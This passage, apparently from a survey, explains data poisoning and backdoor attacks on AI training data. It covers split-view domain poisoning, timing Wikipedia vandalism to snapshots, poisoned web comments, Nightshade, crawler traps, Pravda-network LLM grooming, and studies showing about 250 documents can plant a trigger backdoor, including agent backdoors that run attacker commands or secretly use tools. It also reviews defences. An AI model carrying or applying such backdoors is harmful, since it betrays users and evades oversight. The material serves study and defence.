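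About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six. Those images also had to make up at least half of the visitor's requests. By this standard, they saw more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. Conceptual Captions, by then more than four years old, was still downloaded at least 29 times a month. The count may be too low because it misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses.

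The researchers also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, but its new owner was a domain reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, though the evidence there is weaker because more than 175 million of its images had changed in some way since release and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of their domains.

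### Edits that moderators catch too late

Developers don't crawl Wikipedia page by page, because it forbids that and offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Anyone can vandalise an article, but volunteers usually undo the damage within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will almost certainly be gone before the next snapshot.

The snapshots are predictable, though. When Carlini and colleagues studied them, the English Wikipedia started one on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. The researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. If a bad edit is in place at that moment, it stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the live article ten minutes later.

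Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get a bad edit into the snapshots of 6.5% of Wikipedia articles. An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot or if a moderator removes it before the snapshot. To estimate how often edits would fail, the researchers combined the errors in their own predictions of snapshot times with 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history, which showed how long edits had lasted before somebody reverted them. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour. The 6.5% estimate counts doubtful cases as failures.

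The 6.5% figure assumes one attempt on every article in the encyclopedia and no limits or bans on the accounts responsible, although Wikipedia would surely block anyone who tried. The researchers also picked the best timing in hindsight. The figure is better read as the average chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. An attacker targeting a single article can try again at the next snapshot, or repeat the edit after a moderator reverts it.

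Other languages are often more exposed. Of the 35 the researchers analysed, 22 had higher estimates than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so predictions are more accurate. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia has become a less important source of English training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training set, at 0.067%. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about one in 23,000 documents in Dolma 3.

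### What the defences cost

The old, simple remedy for split-view poisoning is to check each image against a cryptographic hash, which changes if anything in the file changes. Maintainers compute the hash when they index the image. Whoever downloads the image computes it again and discards the image if the hashes differ.

Rejecting every image whose hash has changed stops the attack completely, but websites also change image files for harmless reasons, such as resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions files from 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who required matching hashes would lose 1.8 million usable images to avoid a few poisoned ones. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would save most of those images, but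 an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

By 2024, when the final version of the paper came out, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets had published hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's hashes are optional because, according to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes years earlier, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

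The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack depends on missing protection, but answered that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. They compared the attack to other well-understood software flaws that remain dangerous because people don't apply the known fix. The lost images are one reason people might not apply this one.

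The paper proposed two changes for Wikipedia. The snapshot could visit articles in random order. If moderators need 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism and the snapshot takes 24, a malicious edit made at an arbitrary time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time ($1 - 2.5/24$). Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they changed the procedure.

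Both changes work only if a moderator notices the edit. A poisoned sentence that looks accurate and well written could stay in the article indefinitely, so the attacker would not need to time the edit.

### Comments on other people's pages

Neither defence helps much with Common Crawl, which supplies most of the text for many language models. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and nobody moderates the web as a whole. An attacker doesn't need to own a website, because many pages let strangers post comments.

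Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would end up in training data. They didn't post anything. They took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced real comments in their own copies with poisoned ones, and ran the result through the public software that developers use to prepare training text. The chance of getting through is a product of three terms:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

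Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The pass rate for genuine comments was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, so the filters mostly reject pages with comments rather than detecting poison. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route for poison, because the crawler never saves their text.

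The product is about 0.13%, which Graf and colleagues point out is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This overstates how much an attacker could poison in practice. They would have to comment on every page in Common Crawl that allows it, and the estimate ignores spam filters and moderators, which would delete many of the comments. But most attackers would need far less. In language models, 250 poisoned documents have been enough for a backdoor, and to get that many into a dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random.

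To test the effect on models separately, the researchers mixed known amounts of poison into training text. The poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and checked to which of two statements, identical except for the swapped company names, each model assigned a higher probability. Poison at 0.001% to 0.1% of the text shifted the models towards the favoured company. Further training on clean instruction-following examples removed much of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

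So a comment can end up in the training data, and similar text can bias a small model, but nobody has shown both in one attack on a working system.

### Nightshade

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The best-documented attacks on deployed systems were still on mail filters, such as the 2017 and 2018 campaigns in which spammers reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam". A spammer can soon see whether the next message gets through, but someone who poisons a web page may wait a year for a model to train on it and may never find out whether it had any effect.

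Artists had a reason to poison training data, because developers were training image generators on their work without asking. Nightshade is a free program that alters a picture so that a generator trained on it learns something false. If enough artists use it on their pictures of cars, for example, the generator may draw cows when a user asks for a car.

A dataset may contain billions of pictures, but far fewer have captions about cars, so the attacker has to compete only with those. Ordinary pictures of cars also vary a great deal in their captions, composition and features, and their effects on training partly cancel out. Nightshade makes pictures whose effects add up:

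1. It starts with a picture of a car whose caption is clearly about a car.
2. It takes a typical picture of a cow, produced by an image generator, as a guide.
3. It changes the pixels of the car picture, within a limit meant to keep the change hard to see, until a feature extractor gives it nearly the same features as the cow.

This is feature collision, as in *Poison Frogs*, but with a caption in place of a class label. A person sees a car with a caption about a car, so the poison is clean-label. The generator learns to connect the word "car" with the features of a cow, and a few poisoned images are enough because they all carry features of the same kind of cow. In tests by the attack's designers on Stable Diffusion XL, 50 altered pictures were highly likely to make the model draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car.

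That is a proven effect on a trained model, but the designers added the poison themselves and nobody tried to remove it. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, did try. Anyone can run Nightshade, so they used it to produce as many altered pictures as they needed and trained a network to recognise what it adds. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the added pattern is more regular than the picture underneath. The network suppresses the content of an image $x$ and reconstructs only the pattern, $\hat\delta$. If the reconstruction contains enough information to count as a real pattern, LightShed flags the image and subtracts it:

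$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. Artists are at a disadvantage because developers can apply filters built later to pictures collected today, but artists can't alter copies that others have already downloaded.

Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that hides an artist's style from generators, have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. The figure shows how much artists want such protection, but not how many treated pictures ended up in a training set or whether any commercial generator has changed because of them.

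### Traps for crawlers

In 2026, protest spread from pictures to text and code. Poison Fountain, which started in January, gives website owners links to an endless stream of faulty text and code. The owners hide these links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. The group writes on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider claims that its members work for major American AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

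Other tools look similar but have a different purpose. Nepenthes, released in 2025, traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages to waste their time. Iocaine feeds them nonsense in the hope of making scraping too expensive to be worthwhile (Alden, 2026, *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*). Website owners who use these tools may be content if the crawlers go away.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler traps. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from the crawler trap Nepenthes had also reached FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models. These numbers are small compared with the billions of pages in Common Crawl, but they confirm that material from deployed tools can reach real training data.

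The researchers then tested whether public filters would remove such material. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. The filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. A text filter let through only 16.4% of the nonsense from a crawler trap, but a trivial change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%. The filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct, which for code would mean running it or having somebody read it.

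TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) argues that commercial systems are much harder to poison because companies filter and review their data, and that the damage may fall instead on specialised systems in hospitals or banks, which use narrower datasets and fewer checks. The companies' filters may well be better than the public ones. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the material gets into datasets, not whether it harms models. A third of Poison Fountain's samples had no defect that the researchers could find, and a model could learn from those as it would from any other code.

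### False pages and web search

In many reports of "poisoned" chatbots, the false information came from a web search rather than from training. A chatbot with search access looks up pages while it writes an answer and summarises what it finds, so a false page can change the answer within hours without changing the model's parameters.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the title, the chatbots much more likely found the page through web search than through training, because a day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model.

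Members of a Reddit forum called PoisonAI had a similar success in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search assistant presented their invented story about Donald Trump's death as fact. A security specialist cited in Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) says the model may have been working correctly, because it summarised the false pages its search returned. Companies use the same weakness for marketing. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a forum for biohackers to influence what chatbots recommend.

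Planting a false page for a model to find through search is closer to evasion than to data poisoning, because the attacker changes the input to a trained model. The false answer should disappear once the search stops returning the page. But the page can also end up in the next crawl, so the same campaign may also poison training data.

Government propaganda is the hardest case to classify. In August 2026, a website posing as an American think tank published 124 reports in nine days, totaling over 560,000 words. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Fake US thinktank website funded by Israel*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, a production company had registered the site with the US Justice Department as material distributed for the Israeli government. The site used a file designed to help AI systems read its pages, so it was fairly clearly aimed at them, but it is unclear whether it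 changed any chatbot's answers.

The Pravda network is much larger. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed it as a coordinated group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual language model, summarises later investigations, which found that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its aim was apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

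The audit shows that the stories reach users, but not whether the chatbot learned them in training or found them through a search, because the wrong answer looks the same either way. To find out, an auditor would have to switch off web search, or compare models trained with and without the network's articles. Without waiting for such a test, the developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. They believe they were the first to filter a language model's data for Russian state propaganda in this way.

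## How many poisoned examples are needed: from a percentage to a fixed number

Researchers have usually stated the poison budget as a share of the training set, as Kearns and Li did in their theorem. If an attack needs a fixed share, the attacker must supply ten times as much poison when there is ten times as much clean data, but if it needs a fixed number of examples, the extra clean data gives no protection. A larger dataset may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web also collects more pages that strangers can write on.

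### Early attacks on language models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured the amount of poison as a percentage of the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from first. They trained language models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned data, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of their four attacks to measurably affect the finished chatbots. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish, needed only 0.001%.

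All these models trained on the same amount of text, but developers normally give larger models more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 0.1% of a larger dataset is more poison than one attacker could realistically supply. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead.

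Some earlier studies had already reported how many poisoned examples an attack needed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative, according to Souly and colleagues. But none of the earlier fine-tuning studies that Souly and colleagues reviewed had varied the amount of clean data to see whether the number would change.

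### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

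Each poisoned document starts with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 50 means that each token was as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely ones.

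The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The trigger affected the largest and smallest models about equally, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number that would make up 0.1% of each training set. The last row uses an estimate, cited by Carlini and colleagues, of the training set size for a 500-billion-parameter model. Nobody has tested the attack on a training set that large.

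| Training set | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 6.5 million |

In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean data grow together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could hide some of the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. But the attack also worked about equally well in the runs with half and double the usual data, where the model stays the same size while the clean data varies fourfold.

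Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more of them when they were packed closely together, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

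### Why "near-constant"

The fine-tuning experiments used a more harmful backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended mostly on the number of poisons. They fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

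$n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ is the number of poisons. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisons when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, so the number grows extremely slowly with the dataset. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

The number also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and on the order of the data. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually removed the backdoor.

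### What the 250 figure leaves open

Producing gibberish is a nuisance but not very dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to test then, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will answer them anyway. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and was much smaller than the leading commercial models.

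The backdoors may not survive later training either. Souly and colleagues tested this on the German backdoor by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut its success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 examples nearly eliminated it in Pythia. They didn't test the gibberish models this way, though Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found that a similar backdoor survived later training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

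The experimenters also placed the documents in the training set themselves. An outsider's documents would first have to get through web crawling and filtering, and Graf and colleagues stress that any risk estimate must account for this.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their models learn to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor makes them issue a command the attacker chose. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three further stages of clean training.

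The backdoor survived when 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command in 51% of attempts with the more effective of two triggers. But 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 had almost none. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as showing that such backdoors survive later training, but the study did not show this.

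These runs don't refute the earlier result, because the behaviour is more complicated and mostly appears only after later training has taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. The documents were also shorter. The reported shares imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Counting documents can therefore mislead, as counting spam messages did in the attacks on SpamBayes.

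The low-poison results are also noisy because Hu and colleagues ran each setting only once. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, 21% of the test prompts led the 1.7-billion-parameter model to issue the command at least once in 32 attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on more text, the figure was only 0.8%.

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number it found is much higher. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the researchers tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use one of its tools. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The amount of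 clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one on Llama.

Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned fine-tuning examples for a reliable backdoor, while one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.

Which examples are poisoned can matter as much as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisons fixed, and changed only which training examples carried the poison. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most studies pick these examples at random, so an attacker who chooses carefully may need fewer than those studies report.

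### When the share still matters

A backdoor trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, so training on more clean examples does little to undo what the model learned about the trigger from the poisoned ones. This is probably why adding clean data dilutes the attack so little. By contrast, an attacker who wants to change how a model behaves on ordinary inputs has to counteract the effect of all the clean examples of those inputs.

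*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of an attack on a model's opinions tracked the share of poisoned examples in the training data. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack had no trigger, which fits this explanation.

Indiscriminate damage also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text containing different shares $\varepsilon$ of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text:

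$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$P$ is the perplexity on clean text, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. If perplexity rises from 20 to 21, $\Delta$ is 0.05. Halder and colleagues proved that under standard smoothness assumptions $a$ should generally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. An attacker who wants to degrade a large model for all its users therefore can't rely on a few hundred documents.

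### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they took a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits and trained it further on a mix of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s and 500 poisoned examples, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label "7".

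The network learned to classify patched 0s and 3s as 7s, but it did the same to only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which the attacker had never poisoned. The researchers then added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, which raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced it to 6.2%.

Every 3 labelled "7" also has a patch, so a network trained on the poisoned examples alone could link the label to either the digit or the patch. Clean 3s labelled "3" rule out the digit, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues had faced a related problem with their stamped birds and solved it by making the birds harder to recognise.

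The effect is larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated output written by a copy of itself. Fine-tuning the original model on these lists alone never made it answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

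With 30,000 lists in total, the success rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned. It was zero when all of them were, so a developer who tested only the suspicious examples would have found nothing.

A simple formula reproduces this pattern. If $n_p$ is the number of poisons and $n_c$ the number of clean examples, the model shows the attacker's behaviour at a relative strength of

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

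The number $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisons. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisons and $q = 1$, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. With only 100 poisons, $L$ can never exceed 0.06, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisons.

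With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. Dilution stops helping when the poison becomes so rare that many batches contain none of it. The German backdoor disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers.

The work covers small models and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether dilution strengthens poison in pretraining. Some poisons also work without clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

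Filters that judge each example separately can't account for how the rest of the dataset will change its effect. They can also miss poison for other reasons. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass automated screening.

### A defence that counts poisons

A developer can also limit how much each example can affect the result, without trying to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this for classifiers:

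1. The developer splits the training set into $k$ parts. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each part, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
3. To classify a new input, all $k$ classifiers vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

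An attacker who adds one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. The worst that a single vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then after $r$ poisons the winner still has at least $n_1 - r$ and the runner-up at most $n_2 + r$. The winner is safe as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

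Suppose 170 of 250 classifiers vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 20 vote for other classes. Half the difference between 170 and 60 is 55. With 54 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 116 to 114, and "cat" still wins. With 55, the vote may be tied at 115, so "cat" is guaranteed to win only if the developer's tie-breaking rule favours it.

Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the same vote tolerates 27 altered images. The guarantee holds regardless of whether the poison has the right label, how the attacker made it, or whether anyone could have noticed it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool classifiers trained on clean data.

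Real votes are usually much closer. Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any attack of a given size. The last column gives the number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Poisons tolerated at 50% certified accuracy |
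|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| German road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |

With 250 classifiers, each is trained on about 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and is right about a third of the time. Fewer classifiers would each be more accurate, but $k$ classifiers can never tolerate more than $k/2$ poisoned images. A single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 can reach about 95% accuracy, so the developer gives up a lot of accuracy for a guarantee against a handful of poisoned images.

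The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can only flip labels. The developer can then trust the images, train a shared feature extractor on all of them without their labels, and split up only the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers built this way reached 89% accuracy, and certified accuracy was still 50% after 392 label flips.

With voting, a larger dataset again gives more protection. If the developer doubles both the training set and the number of classifiers, and the votes split in the same proportions, a vote of 170 to 60 becomes 340 to 120, and the tolerance doubles from about 55 poisoned examples to about 110. The attacker then has to supply a fixed share of the data.

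*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

Splitting the training data among separate models that vote would be impractical for a large language model. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, a five-hundredth of the original size. The developer would also have to run all 500 models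 for every answer and find a way for them to vote on text, because two good answers rarely use the same words.
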